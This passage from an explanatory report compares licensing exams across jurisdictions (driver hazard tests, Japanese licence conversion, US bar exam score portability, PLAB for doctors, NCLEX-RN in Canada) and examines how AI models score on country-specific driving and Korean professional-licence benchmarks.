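An authority can also copy the format of a hazard test and film its own clips. Ventsislavova, Sucha and colleagues did this in *Adapting hazard perception testing to the Czech driving context* (2026), with 225 Czech drivers who had never taken a hazard test. They randomly assigned 119 drivers to a button-press test and 106 to a prediction test. Each test had 18 clips, 12 of which appeared in both.

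Both versions separated the experienced drivers from the novices. In the button-press version, experienced drivers caught 75% of the hazards and novices caught 42%. On the British five-point scale, experienced drivers averaged 3.0 and novices 2.1. In the prediction version, experienced drivers were right 78% of the time and novices 48%. Neither version was clearly better at telling the groups apart.

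These gaps are much larger than in the three-country study, partly because the Czech team chose its material carefully. It began with 17 hours of film and 79 hazards. Nine experts reviewed a shortlist of 37, and 40 drivers then tried out 31 of those to show which ones separated novices from experienced drivers. The main study used different drivers, so the result is not circular, but a less selective test might have found smaller gaps. The age difference was also much wider than among the UK drivers in 2019, with the experienced drivers averaging about 40 and the novices about 20.

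The Czech results suggest that the button press itself can work outside Britain and Australia. Ventsislavova and colleagues also cite successful versions from Thailand and China, where roads are more dangerous. The Thai instructions were to look for "traffic conflicts" instead of hazards, which may leave less room for different ideas of what counts as dangerous.

A test that works within one country may still be unfair when used to compare drivers from different countries. The Czech study tested only Czech drivers, so it cannot show whether their threshold differs from British drivers'.

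### Whether a test should measure the threshold

Removing the threshold makes a test fairer between countries, but the test may then no longer measure something that affects safety. A driver who correctly predicts that a van will pull out can still hit it if they don't slow down because the situation seems harmless.

Lee, Sheppard and Crundall found in *Cross-cultural effects on the perception and appraisal of approaching motorcycles at junctions* (2015) that Malaysian drivers were more likely than UK drivers to judge it safe to pull out on the same roads. They suggest that such judgements might contribute to Malaysia's high accident rate.

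The Czech study found a similar pattern. In the button-press test, drivers who had been in a collision had 46% lower odds of catching a hazard than drivers who had not, after the researchers accounted for experience. They also responded more slowly. In the prediction test, the two groups scored almost the same, at 65% and 64%. One explanation is that both groups understood the traffic equally well, but those who had crashed were slower to decide that they needed to act.

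That conclusion is tentative. Only 41 people in the button-press group and 34 in the prediction group had been in a collision. Drivers reported their own collisions, including those that weren't their fault. The uncertainty ranges for the two tests overlap, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Ventsislavova describes a Lithuanian study more favourable to prediction tests, in which novices with higher scores had been involved in fewer crashes.

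A high threshold may also suit some roads better than others. In very dense traffic, a driver who braked for every minor conflict might hold up everyone behind and risk being hit. Waiting longer to brake could be dangerous on a fast, quiet road where other drivers expect early braking. None of these experiments tested whether people adjust their threshold after moving to another country, so a score from their first week there might be a poor predictor of how they drive a year later.

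In the three-country study, Ventsislavova and colleagues recommend that authorities still measure the threshold, separately from the ability to predict hazards, along with how drivers respond. An authority could then tell whether a newcomer failed to notice a danger or noticed it and considered it acceptable. These two problems probably call for different training. The authority would still need evidence about which threshold is safest on its own roads.

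That evidence would have to come from following drivers after they take the test. The Czech and Lithuanian comparisons use collisions from before the test, and a crash can change how cautiously someone drives. According to Ventsislavova, Spain, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic have all explored adding a prediction test to their licensing systems, but the trials have not yet produced official collision statistics.

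## People who carry a licence or a score across a border

When people move to a new jurisdiction, the authorities there may accept their old licence, convert it after a shorter test, or require the whole exam again. For some of these rules, there are data on how the newcomers did afterwards.

The data are hard to interpret because the exam's content, its pass mark and the group of people taking it can all change at once, and any of these changes can affect the pass rate. The four cases in the table differ in which of the three stayed the same.

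| Case | Content | Pass mark | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's test for holders of foreign licences, before and after October 2025 | More questions, without pictures | Up from 70% to 90% on the written part | Visitors can no longer apply |
| An American bar exam score sent to another state | Identical | Differs by up to 10 points | The same person |
| Doctors who trained abroad and doctors who trained in the UK | Different qualifying exams | Set separately | Different schools, languages and careers |
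| Canada's switch to an American nursing exam in 2015 | A different exam | Set separately | Similar graduates of the same schools |

### Driving licences

Under a 2006 directive, European Union countries recognise each other's driving licences without a new test. A driver who passed in Austria may drive in Poland, even though Genschow and colleagues found a wide gap between the two countries' pass rates in their survey.

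The directive sets minimum standards for the tests and lets people get a licence only in a country where they normally live or have studied for at least six months. Without that residence rule, weak candidates could travel to wherever the test was easiest. Licences from that country would then become worse evidence of safe driving, even if its test never changed.

UK residents with a car licence from a listed country, such as Australia, Japan or South Africa, can exchange it without a test. People from unlisted countries, such as the United States and India, may drive for 12 months after they move and must then pass the British tests. An American with a clean record over thirty years therefore has to take the hazard perception test, while someone who passed in Japan last year does not. The 12 months are an odd compromise, because they let many newcomers get to work but allow them to drive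 untested when they know British roads least.

Japan waives its tests for drivers from some countries, including the UK and France, and until October 2025 the written test for everyone else was easy. According to Unseen Japan, it had 10 questions, was available in 24 languages and required only seven correct answers. About 68,000 foreigners converted their licences in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2015. A Japanese licence also allowed Chinese visitors to drive in 101 countries, so lenient conversion in Japan could affect countries that had no say in it.

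The new rules require applicants to prove that they live in Japan, the South China Morning Post reported in *Japan tightens rules for foreign driving licence conversions after spike in crashes*. The written test now has 50 questions without illustrations and a pass mark of 90%, according to Gaijin World's *Foreign Driver’s License Conversion Tightened*. Police also made the driving test stricter.

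Jiji Press, in *Stricter Screenings Halve Japan Driver’s License Conversion Pass Rates*, gives the national results:

| | 2024 | October to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written test | 92.5% | 42.8% (11,716 of 27,354) |
| Driving test | 30.4% | 13.1% (3,041 of 23,245) |

For an applicant with average chances and one try at each part, the chance of passing both fell from about 28% to about 6%.

The new pass mark could account for the whole fall in the written results, even if the questions had stayed equally hard. An applicant with an 85% chance of answering any question on Japanese traffic law correctly has a 95% chance of getting at least seven out of 10, but only a 54% chance of getting at least nine. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 45, the same applicant has a 22% chance of passing, because luck matters less in a longer test.

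This does not prove that the questions stayed equally hard, and removing the pictures may well have made them harder for people reading in a second language. The candidates also changed. If visitors had usually been less prepared than residents, excluding them should have raised the pass rate, and the new test is even stricter than it appears from the figures. But the best-organised applicants may have rushed to convert before October, which could have lowered the pass rate.

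Results also varied within Japan. SoraNews24 (2025) reported that the pass rate for the driving test in Mie Prefecture fell from about 20% to 1.8%, far below the national figure. Examiners there may be stricter, or applicants may be weaker.

The government acted after a series of crashes involving foreign drivers. But when the number of people converting licences more than doubles, crashes among them can double without anyone driving worse. A fair comparison has to account for the number of drivers and the distance they drive.

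Suppose 1,000 newcomers drive 4,000 kilometres each in a year and have 24 crashes, while 1,000 local drivers cover 12,000 kilometres each and have 48. The newcomers have half as many crashes per driver, but 50% more per kilometre (6 per million against 4). An insurer setting an annual premium might care about crashes per driver. Crashes per kilometre are a better measure of skill, though they can be unfair to people who drive little, because more of their driving tends to be on town streets with many junctions. Researchers would have to match the kind of road as well as the distance, and then check whether any difference fades as newcomers gain local experience. A difference would be a good argument for a permanent bar to exchanging licences only if it remained after both steps.

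Retesting also creates a burden, which falls mostly on people who drive well. Suppose 950 of 1,000 experienced newcomers are safe, and a test passes 90% of safe drivers and 30% of unsafe ones. It will fail 95 safe drivers and 35 unsafe ones, so nearly three quarters of those who fail are safe. If everyone who failed took the test once more with the same chances of passing, about 10 safe drivers and 25 unsafe ones would still be without a licence. The second attempt gives the authority a much better result, but 95 safe drivers have to wait and pay for another test. News On Japan's *Foreigners Failing to Pass Driving School Exams Is Skyrocketing* (2026) found that applicants in Japan were increasingly turning to driving schools.

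### One bar exam score in two states

Most US states use the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which produces a portable score that another jurisdiction can accept without a new test. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) develops the exam, but each state sets its own pass mark, currently from 260 to 270 out of 400. Different states can therefore judge the same performance against different pass marks.

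A law graduate who scores 266 on the bar exam passes in New York but would need four more points to pass in Texas, Massachusetts or Pennsylvania. The result differs only because the states set different pass marks for the same exam.

*Minimum Passing UBE Score, by Jurisdiction*, in NCBE's magazine *The Bar Examiner*, confirms that a score too low for the state where someone earned it may still be good enough elsewhere. A graduate who scores 262 in Texas fails there but meets Minnesota's mark of 260. The receiving state can add other requirements, such as a character check.

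Even the same state can treat a score differently over time. FindLaw reports that Washington lowered its pass mark by six points and applied the change to scores going back to 2020. Some people who had failed could then apply for a licence without retaking the exam.

The pass marks have moved closer together. In 2019 they ranged from 260 in Alabama to 280 in Alaska, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. A score of 275 would then have passed in Texas but failed in Colorado, which required 276. Today it would pass in every UBE state, a change that required no improvement in the exam or the candidates.

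Pass rates on a shared exam also depend on who takes it. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) lists a pass mark of 260 for Alabama and 270 for North Carolina. In July 2026, 52% passed in Alabama and 76% in North Carolina, despite North Carolina's higher pass mark.

Much of the gap between Alabama's and North Carolina's overall pass rates comes from Alabama's larger share of repeat candidates. In Alabama, 77% of first-time candidates and 13% of repeaters passed; in North Carolina, 82% and 37% did. These rates imply that about 61% of Alabama's candidates were taking the exam for the first time, compared with about 87% of North Carolina's. With North Carolina's share of first-time candidates, Alabama's overall pass rate would have been about 68%, closing roughly two thirds of the gap. The calculation is approximate because states define "first-time" differently.

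The exam differs slightly between states because local graders mark the written answers. Under the traditional system, they compare each answer with others from the same state, and the scores are then adjusted to match that state's results on the multiple-choice part. An essay could therefore get a lower score in a state with unusually good writers. Foster and Gutowski criticise this relative scoring in *Breaking the Cycle* and challenge the assumption that essay and multiple-choice skills go together.

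A receiving state also has to trust the office that handled the score. Reason's *Arkansas Bar Official Allegedly Transferred Points from Some Bar Examinees to Others* (2026) reprints a statement by the Arkansas Supreme Court about a former official charged with 65 counts of tampering with a public record. The court says there is evidence that she moved points between candidates and raised some to the pass mark of 270. It found discrepancies in at least eight sittings between 2020 and 2025. The charges remain unproven. If altered scores went to other states, those states would have had little chance of noticing, because an altered 270 looks the same as a genuine one.

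### The NextGen bar exam

In July 2026 ten jurisdictions gave the first NextGen UBE, which changes both the content and the scoring of the older exam and will gradually replace it. The new exam tests seven skills, including legal research, legal writing, negotiation and advising clients, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). It takes nine hours instead of 12, according to NKU Chase College of Law's *Legacy UBE vs. NextGen UBE*.

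Candidates get a single score between 500 and 750. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability* explains that local graders still mark the written answers, but now follow the same detailed instructions everywhere. NCBE then calculates the final scores and adjusts for small differences in difficulty between versions. This should make a score depend less on where the candidate sat the exam.

Graduates can still transfer their score, but each state decides whether to accept it and what to require. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* lists passing scores from 610 to 620. A graduate with 616 passes in Maryland but would fall short in Massachusetts once it adopts the exam. A 266 on the current exam has much the same result in those two states.

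To help states choose, NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) matches each old pass mark with a new one, from 610 for an old mark of 260 to 620 for an old mark of 270. NCBE compared the results of people who took both the July 2024 bar exam and a prototype of the new one. More than 80 panellists from 43 jurisdictions also judged what a minimally qualified lawyer should achieve, and NCBE modelled how different marks would affect pass rates. This evidence is far better than any available for matching two countries' driving tests, though NCBE acknowledges that results from a prototype will not perfectly reflect those from the real exam.

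NCBE nevertheless warns against comparing scores on the two exams. This is consistent with matching the pass marks, because a 268 and a 618 may be about equally hard to reach even if one person earns the 268 by remembering a lot of law and another earns the 618 by handling clients well. States that accept both kinds of score still have to set a pass mark for each. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Acceptance of Transferred Scores From NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2025) covers scores from an exam that Illinois itself will not give until February 2028. Illinois has set its NextGen pass mark at 620, four points above the recommended equivalent of its present 266.

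Maryland, Connecticut and Missouri switched to the new exam in July 2026 and adopted the recommended equivalents of their old pass marks. Their results can be compared with those of the four largest jurisdictions that kept both the old exam and the old pass mark.

| Jurisdiction | Exam in July 2026 | Passed in July 2025 | Passed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | NextGen | 63% | 69% |
| Connecticut | NextGen | 58% | 63% |
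| Missouri | NextGen | 79% | 77% |
| New York | Old UBE | 70% | 67% |
| Texas | Old UBE | 75% | 70% |
| Illinois | Old UBE | 74% | 71% |
| District of Columbia | Old UBE | 80% | 75% |

Pass rates fell by three to five points where nothing changed. They rose in two of the three states that switched, and fell by only two points in Missouri. This suggests that the new exam may have been slightly easier to pass at the matching mark, but the difference could also be due to chance or better preparation. There has been only one sitting, and Connecticut's rise amounts to about 22 people. Oregon's pass rate rose by five points, but Oregon also lowered its mark to 615 for the first sitting, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the new exam.

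Washington's figures are the least informative. A technical failure at the exam site left 647 people unable to take the test. Hill (2026) reports in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* that 171 people took a replacement exam in September and that the state offered others admission without one. Washington's 74% pass rate covers only 280 people, down from 780 the year before. Those who accepted admission without an exam can practise in Washington but have no score from that exam to take to another state.

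### Doctors who enter UK practice through PLAB

Researchers have been able to follow doctors well beyond the entry exam. To work in the UK, most doctors who trained outside Europe have had to pass two tests set by the Professional and Linguistic Assessments Board (PLAB) of the General Medical Council (GMC), the UK regulator. PLAB 1 is a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge. In PLAB 2, candidates examine and talk to people playing patients. The GMC wanted a pass to mean that a doctor was as good as a UK graduate finishing their first year of work.

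Nobody could check this directly, because UK graduates did not take PLAB and doctors from abroad had not taken UK medical schools' final exams. Each school also set its own finals, so UK degrees did not represent a single standard. McManus and Wakeford, in *PLAB and UK graduates’ performance on MRCP(UK) and MRCGP examinations* (2014), therefore compared the two groups on exams that both took later: the MRCP(UK), for doctors training in hospital medicine, and the MRCGP, for those training as general practitioners. The largest comparison covered 7,829 PLAB doctors and 18,532 UK graduates.

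PLAB scores predicted later results. PLAB 1 scores correlated with the later knowledge tests at 0.39 to 0.52, and PLAB 2 scores correlated with the later clinical exams at 0.27 and 0.32. Since these figures cover only people who had passed PLAB, the correlations among all candidates would probably be higher.

But PLAB doctors did much worse than UK graduates on average. The table gives the gap in standard deviations of the UK graduates' scores. The last column assumes that those scores follow a bell curve.

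| Later exam | Gap | Share of UK graduates who beat the average PLAB doctor |
|---|---|---|
| MRCP(UK) Part 1, knowledge | 0.94 | 83% |
| MRCP(UK) Part 2, knowledge | 0.91 | 82% |
| MRCP(UK) clinical exam | 1.40 | 92% |
| MRCGP knowledge test | 1.01 | 84% |
| MRCGP clinical exam | 1.82 | 97% |

So PLAB ranked doctors from abroad reasonably well, but a pass did not mean what the GMC wanted. McManus and Wakeford estimated that equal average results would require raising the PLAB 1 pass mark by about 27 marks, from typically about 125 out of roughly 200 (around 63%) to around 77%. The PLAB 2 pass mark would have needed to rise by 15 or 16 marks.

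Tiffin, Illing and colleagues (2014), in *Annual Review of Competence Progression (ARCP) performance of doctors*, used a different measure, the yearly reviews that decide whether trainee doctors can move on. PLAB doctors were more likely than UK graduates to get a less satisfactory outcome, but those who had beaten the PLAB 1 pass mark by at least 32 marks did about as well. That margin is close to the increase McManus and Wakeford calculated from exams. According to Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, the second study proposed higher pass marks and stronger English, or possibly a new testing system.

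The two studies provide strong evidence that the pass mark was too low for the GMC's stated aim. The reasons the groups differed are less clear. PLAB doctors may have received worse training after they arrived, which McManus and Wakeford could not take into account. The people who took each exam were also not random samples, because doctors choose their specialties and training programmes select from those who apply. *UK nationals who received their medical degrees abroad* describes how doctors who already have a licence compete nationally for these training places.

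The later exams might also have been unfair to doctors from abroad. In a 2013 report that McManus and Wakeford discuss, Esmail and Roberts found that international graduates were 14.7 times as likely as UK graduates to fail the MRCGP clinical exam, after adjusting for age, sex and results on the knowledge test. Esmail and Roberts could not rule out racial bias among examiners or the people playing patients. McManus and Wakeford replied that their own analyses of examiners' and candidates' ethnicity had found little sign of it. Such bias also could not explain the gap on computer-marked tests, though it might help explain why the clinical gap was larger.

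Language is another possible cause. English scores added little to McManus and Wakeford's predictions once they had accounted for PLAB 1 scores. But candidates normally had to reach a high minimum in English before they could take PLAB, so their English scores varied less and any effect of language would be harder to detect. The more recent *Language of primary medical qualification and differential MRCGP exam attainment* found that international graduates with higher listening scores did better on both the knowledge and the clinical parts of the MRCGP.

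It is also debatable whether a licensing exam, which sets a minimum, should aim for equal averages. McManus and Wakeford acknowledge that "equivalent" could instead mean that every PLAB doctor is at least as good as the weakest UK graduate on the register. If both groups' scores had the same spread, about 63% of PLAB doctors would score above the weakest tenth of UK graduates, even with a gap of 0.94 standard deviations between the averages. A pass mark that equalised the averages would exclude some of these doctors while weaker UK graduates kept their licences.

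About 1,281 doctors a year passed PLAB between 2008 and 2012, as many as four or five medium-sized UK medical schools produce, so excluding them would have been a significant loss. Meanwhile, the UK registered most doctors from other European countries under reciprocal arrangements, without PLAB, so whether doctors had to take the test depended on the country where they had trained.

In 2014 the GMC raised the overall English score it required, a change that McManus and Wakeford expected to matter less than a higher PLAB pass mark. It also limited the number of attempts at PLAB and introduced a redesigned PLAB 2 in 2016. Since then it has introduced the Medical Licensing Assessment, which UK students must pass too, and has based PLAB on the same content list. Shared content makes the two routes easier to compare, but their pass marks are equivalent only if the exams are also equally hard.

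### An American nursing exam in Canada

In January 2015, Canadian nursing regulators outside Quebec replaced the country's own exam for registered nurses with the NCLEX-RN, so candidates seeking a licence in Canada began taking an exam developed by American nursing boards. The old exam had a fixed set of questions. The NCLEX-RN is adaptive, so a computer chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. The test usually ends when the computer can place the candidate above or below the pass mark with 95% confidence.

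On the old exam, well over 80% of Canadian graduates had passed at the first attempt, but in 2015 only about 70% did. The graduates came from the same schools as before, and their nursing is unlikely to have become so much worse in a year. But the exam's content, format and pass mark had all changed, so it is impossible to tell from the fall alone which change caused it.

A comparison with the United States rules out one of these causes. About 85% of American graduates passed on their first attempt that year, with the same pass mark and questions from the same pool. Canadian graduates may have known less of the exam's content or been less used to its style. American schools had been preparing students for the exam for years.

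Critics, including nursing schools and unions, argued that Canadian students were losing marks because the exam reflected American practice. Supporters replied that new nurses do much the same work in both countries and that Canadian nurses had helped review the questions. Both sides could be partly right. A dangerous potassium level is the same in Toronto and Chicago, but nurses in the two cities may differ in what they can do without asking a doctor. To settle this, researchers would have to compare Canadians and Americans of equal overall ability on each question and see whether the Canadians did worse mainly on the disputed ones.

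French-speaking candidates had the worst results. Fewer than a third of those who took the exam in French in 2015 passed at the first attempt, although the number of French-speaking candidates was small. The pass mark was the same in both languages, so the likely causes are the translation, the preparation and the candidates themselves. Critics said that the French was awkward and that there was too little practice material in French, since most of it was in English. If the translation made questions harder to understand, the exam lacked measurement invariance. But poor preparation would lower scores even with a perfect translation.

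Over the next few years, the first-attempt pass rate for Canadian graduates rose to about 80%. The American boards had not changed the pass mark, so the recovery probably came from students and schools adapting to the exam.

In doing so, they may have learned more nursing, such as how to recognise dangerous symptoms sooner, which would have benefited patients. Or they may have learned only American conventions and how to cope with an adaptive test, which would have raised the pass rate without changing care. The recovery also doesn't show whether the candidates who failed in 2015 would have been safe nurses. To find out, researchers would need to compare the later work of nurses who passed on their first attempt with that of nurses who passed after several.

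## AI models given exams from several countries

Comparisons of exam results between countries usually involve different people, with different schooling and different amounts of practice. A single AI model can take every country's exam, and it does not get tired or learn between exams, so a gap between its scores in two countries cannot come from a difference between candidates.

The gap in scores can still come from the exams, because one country's questions may be harder. It can also come from the models' training data, which may include far more text and images about American roads than about Japanese ones.

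### Road scenes from six countries

IDKB, a dataset from 2024, collects driving handbooks and theory questions from several countries. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) focuses on situations in which countries' rules differ. It has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about real road scenes from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. The questions never name the country, so a model has to work it out from clues such as signs, number plates and lane markings.

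The researchers listed 13 kinds of situation in which law, enforcement or road layout varies, including roundabouts, bus lanes and school zones. They wrote down each country's rule, then used AI tools to search public driving footage for matching scenes and to draft the questions. To check that the answer depended on the place, they kept each scene fixed and swapped in the other countries' rules. This step and some basic quality checks cut about 17,000 questions to 5,800. Finally, another AI model, which agreed with human experts 91% of the time, removed questions it classified as wrong or ambiguous, though a few faulty ones probably remain.

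Nearly identical pictures can have different correct answers in exams from different countries. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light and the driver wants to make the turn that does not cross oncoming traffic. In the US and China, this is a right turn. Many US states allow it after a full stop unless a sign forbids it, and drivers in China can often make it, depending on the city. In India, Japan, Singapore and the UK, traffic keeps left, so it is a left turn, and the driver normally has to wait for green, although India allows the turn on red at junctions with a free left turn sign.

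The benchmark deliberately consists almost entirely of questions whose answers depend on the country, so it is a poor guide to how a model would do on a whole driving theory test. A real test also covers subjects such as braking distances, where the answers are much the same everywhere, so the gaps between countries are probably larger on the benchmark than they would be on real exams.

Ma and colleagues tested seven existing models that read both text and images. All were small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers left out companies' closed models, partly because they wanted models they could retrain. The results are therefore not direct evidence about the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable.

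Overall scores ranged from 42.2% to 61.0%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 57.9%. On perception questions, which are about what a scene contains, it scored 97.0% for the US and 16.4% for Japan.

A score that far below guessing suggests a systematic mistake. Many of the Japanese questions are about road signs, and a Japanese stop sign is an inverted triangle, which means "give way" in Britain and many other countries. A model that read every such sign as "give way" would do worse than one that guessed. Signs are a likelier explanation than driving on the left, which Ma and colleagues also mention, because the same model scored 85.0% and 90.2% on perception for the UK and India, where people also drive on the left.

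On planning questions, about what the driver should do, the model scored higher for Japan (77.5%) than for the US (67.0%), so it was not bad at Japanese roads in general.

### What happens when a model gets the local rule

The researchers added the relevant Japanese rule to each question, without naming the country, and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write out its reasoning. Its perception score for Japan rose from 16.4% to 82.4%. When the model wrote out its reasoning without being given the rule, the score rose only to 18.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from the rule.

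The other models followed a similar pattern. The table gives their scores on perception questions, in per cent.

| Model | US | Japan | US, with the rule | Japan, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0 | 16.4 | 90.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.4 | 15.6 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.4 | 17.6 | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 91.9 | 31.9 | 93.4 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 81.7 | 22.4 | 82.2 | 79.0 |
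| Gemma3-12B | 71.1 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 91.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64.5 | 2.0 | 60.9 | 47.1 |

Without the rules, the American scores were almost useless for predicting which model would do best in Japan. Gemma3-12B came sixth in the US and first in Japan. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven models, only 8 finished in the same order in both countries, 6 of them because LLaVA-1.6-7B came last in each. With the rules, 17 pairs finished in the same order and one more tied in Japan.

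One would expect this if the models differed in general skill and a lack of local knowledge was hiding the difference. It supports the view that general skill carries over, at least between candidates who have all learned the local rules. But the evidence is limited to seven models and one kind of question.

Some of the models' skill may also have little to do with roads. Ma and colleagues retested four of the models without the pictures. InternVL3-8B scored 61.0% overall with the picture but no rule, and 65.5% with the rule but no picture. The other three also did better with only the rule than with only the picture. The researchers had picked out the exact clause that each question depended on, and that clause often gave away much of the answer.

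Drivers abroad have to find the relevant rule themselves, so giving a model the country's whole handbook is a fairer test than giving it only the right clause. Ma and colleagues tested three existing models both ways. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 83% to 51% on planning questions when given the whole handbook, while InternVL3-8B and Gemma3-12B did about as well either way on all four kinds of question. The paper concludes that existing models get noticeably worse when they have to find the rule themselves, but its figures support this only for Qwen3-VL-8B.

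An irrelevant clause from the same handbook was much less useful. InternVL3-8B scored 63% on perception with an irrelevant clause and 88% with the right one. A system that looks up local rules therefore has to find the right rule, and these models were poor at ignoring one that did not apply.

The researchers also sorted by hand about 500 wrong answers from InternVL3-8B and a retrained version of it. In 84% of its errors on Japan and 77% of those on India, the original model mainly failed to apply the local rule, rather than misreading the picture. In one example, the model was asked what a school warning sign looks like. It correctly identified the UK, India and China from clues in the scenes, but described a yellow diamond each time. The British sign is a white triangle with a red border.

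Retraining helped, although it is hard to say how much. Ma and colleagues trained two models to answer without the handbook as they would have answered with it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 57.9% to 75.7% overall, and from 16.4% to 97.2% on Japanese perception. But the researchers trained it on the same 5,053 questions they used to score it. Although they did not give it the correct answers, they trained it to match the answers it would have given to those questions with the handbook.

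The retrained model scored 28.1% on questions about Japanese rules that the scene may not reveal, hardly better than its 26.7% before retraining. That looks more like practice with particular signs than an understanding of Japanese traffic law. The other retrained model, InternVL3-8B, improved more on those questions, from 27.1% to 48.6%. New questions from the same six countries would test both models better.

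### American driving handbooks

Changing the task can matter as much as changing the country. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) presents DriveQA, a benchmark based on the official driving handbooks of all 50 US states and the District of Columbia. It has about 26,000 text questions and 448,000 questions about pictures, many of which come from a driving simulator.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 92.0% on the text questions when it could consult passages from the handbooks, the highest score among the models tested. But GPT-4o had also drafted the questions from those handbooks, and people then checked them. Drafting the questions may have given it an advantage, for example if it wrote wrong options that it could easily reject.

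GPT-4o scored 97.3% on text questions about right of way and lane choice. When it had to work out from pictures of junctions which vehicle should go first, it scored between 50.5% and 60.4%, depending on the layout and camera angle. It recognised about 94% of traffic signs, so its difficulty was not with pictures in general. It could apparently recall the priority rules but often could not apply them to cars on a road. Its text score was a poor guide to its picture score, even though both tests covered the same country's rules.

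Among the text categories that Wei and colleagues highlight, GPT-4o scored lowest on speed and distance limits, at 76.7%. They attribute such results to trouble with numbers. Another possible reason is that American speed limits vary by state. A question drafted from one state's handbook may have a different answer in another state, so even a perfect memory for numbers would not help unless the question named the state. Scores for each state would help separate the two explanations, but the main results pool all 51 jurisdictions.

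The choice of wrong options also made a large difference. On a harder set of 1,249 text questions, GPT-4o's score fell from 92.0% to 78.9%. Its score on signs fell from 94.1% to 79.4% when the wrong options came from the same category as the right one (for example, all warning signs). Under Britain's 86% pass mark for the theory questions, GPT-4o would have passed the original text test and failed the harder one, even though the model and country were the same.

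### Fourteen Korean licences

Professional exams offer a clearer comparison between subjects, because the same country sets them and the same model can take them all. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) built KMMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 2,822 multiple-choice questions from the exams for 14 South Korean professional licences. They took the questions from official government files for the most recent year to reduce the chance that models had been trained on them.

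The models were much better at medicine than at law. The table gives results for two of the best, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning turned on. Judicial scriveners prepare legal documents, and herb pharmacists dispense traditional remedies.

| Exam | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 97% | 93% |
| Herb pharmacist | 95% | 93% |
| Pharmacist | 94% | 93% |
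| Doctor of Korean medicine | 83% | 76% |
| Public accountant | 75% | 79% |
| Patent attorney | 65% | 74% |
| Judicial scrivener | 55% | 50% |
| Lawyer | 49% | 56% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The gap between subjects is more interesting than the scores. The obvious explanation is that laws vary by jurisdiction while human biology does not.

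Hong and colleagues tested this explanation with MMMLU, a translated version of a popular English benchmark. Its law questions are about American law even when translated into Korean. Four models scored similarly on the translated medical questions and the Korean medical licensing exams, but their scores on translated law and Korean law differed much more. A developer could reasonably use the translated test to estimate how a model handles Korean medicine, but the results would be misleading for Korean law.

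The Korean law exams may also be harder than the translated questions for reasons unrelated to place. To rule this out, researchers would need Korean and American lawyers to take both sets. The herb pharmacist exam is a bigger complication, because o1 scored 95% on it even though traditional Korean medicine is at least as local as Korean law and the US has no close equivalent of the licence. Local knowledge can still be easy for a model, perhaps because the training data covers it well or the exam mostly requires recall.

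Step-by-step reasoning helped on some exams but not others. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 68% to 79% on the accountancy exam but fell from 56% to 50% on the judicial scrivener exam. Most of the other models that Hong and colleagues compared with and without reasoning also gained little on the scrivener exam. Calculation is a general skill that more steps can improve, but a model cannot work out by reasoning which deadline the Korean legislature chose.

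Differences in scoring can also look like differences in ability. All the questions were in Korean, but the team tested instructions in both Korean and English. Llama-4-Scout, a model from Meta, scored 58% with English instructions and 29% with Korean ones. Its score fell because, with Korean instructions, it ended its answers with an English phrase instead of the required Korean format. Most of the other models' scores changed by only a point or two. The team reported whichever version gave the better average. This is sensible for measuring knowledge, but it can overstate how well a model would perform for Korean users who instruct it in Korean.

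### Why the higher score earned fewer licences

Across all the questions, o1 scored 78.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 77.7%, a difference of about 11 questions. But Claude passed 12 of the 14 exams, while o1 passed 10.

To pass most of the exams, a candidate needs an average of at least 60% and at least 40% in every subject, so a high average is not enough. Three other models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, scored more than 85% on the pharmacist exam but failed because of its law section, which tests the rules for dispensing medicines in Korea. This legal knowledge is the hardest part to carry between countries, and an overall score would not have shown that the models lacked it.

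The minimum score in each subject only partly explains why o1 passed fewer exams than Claude, although Hong and colleagues give it as the reason. The lawyers' exam has a different rule, under which a certain proportion of the best candidates pass. The team used a typical cut-off of 54.2% for it, and o1 scored 49.3%. On the other exam that o1 failed and Claude passed, o1 averaged more than 60%, so it must have missed a subject minimum.

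Claude narrowly passed the law exam, answering 84 of the 150 questions correctly when 82 were needed. Another year's questions could easily have reversed the result. Both models failed the accountancy exam despite averaging 75% or more. They also failed the judicial scrivener exam, which has no required average but requires at least 40% in each subject.

Two other OpenAI models also ranked differently by average score and by number of exams passed. GPT-4.1 scored slightly lower than o3 overall (73.0% against 73.6%) but passed 10 exams to o3's 9. Anyone choosing a model for work in Korea would get a different answer from each measure, and neither shows whether the model could do the job.

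A model's pass also covers less than a person's, because it means meeting the official standard on the multiple-choice text questions only. The evaluation left out questions with pictures, which matter a lot in some medical exams, and the later stages in which candidates write out their answers.

### Translated tests compared with native ones

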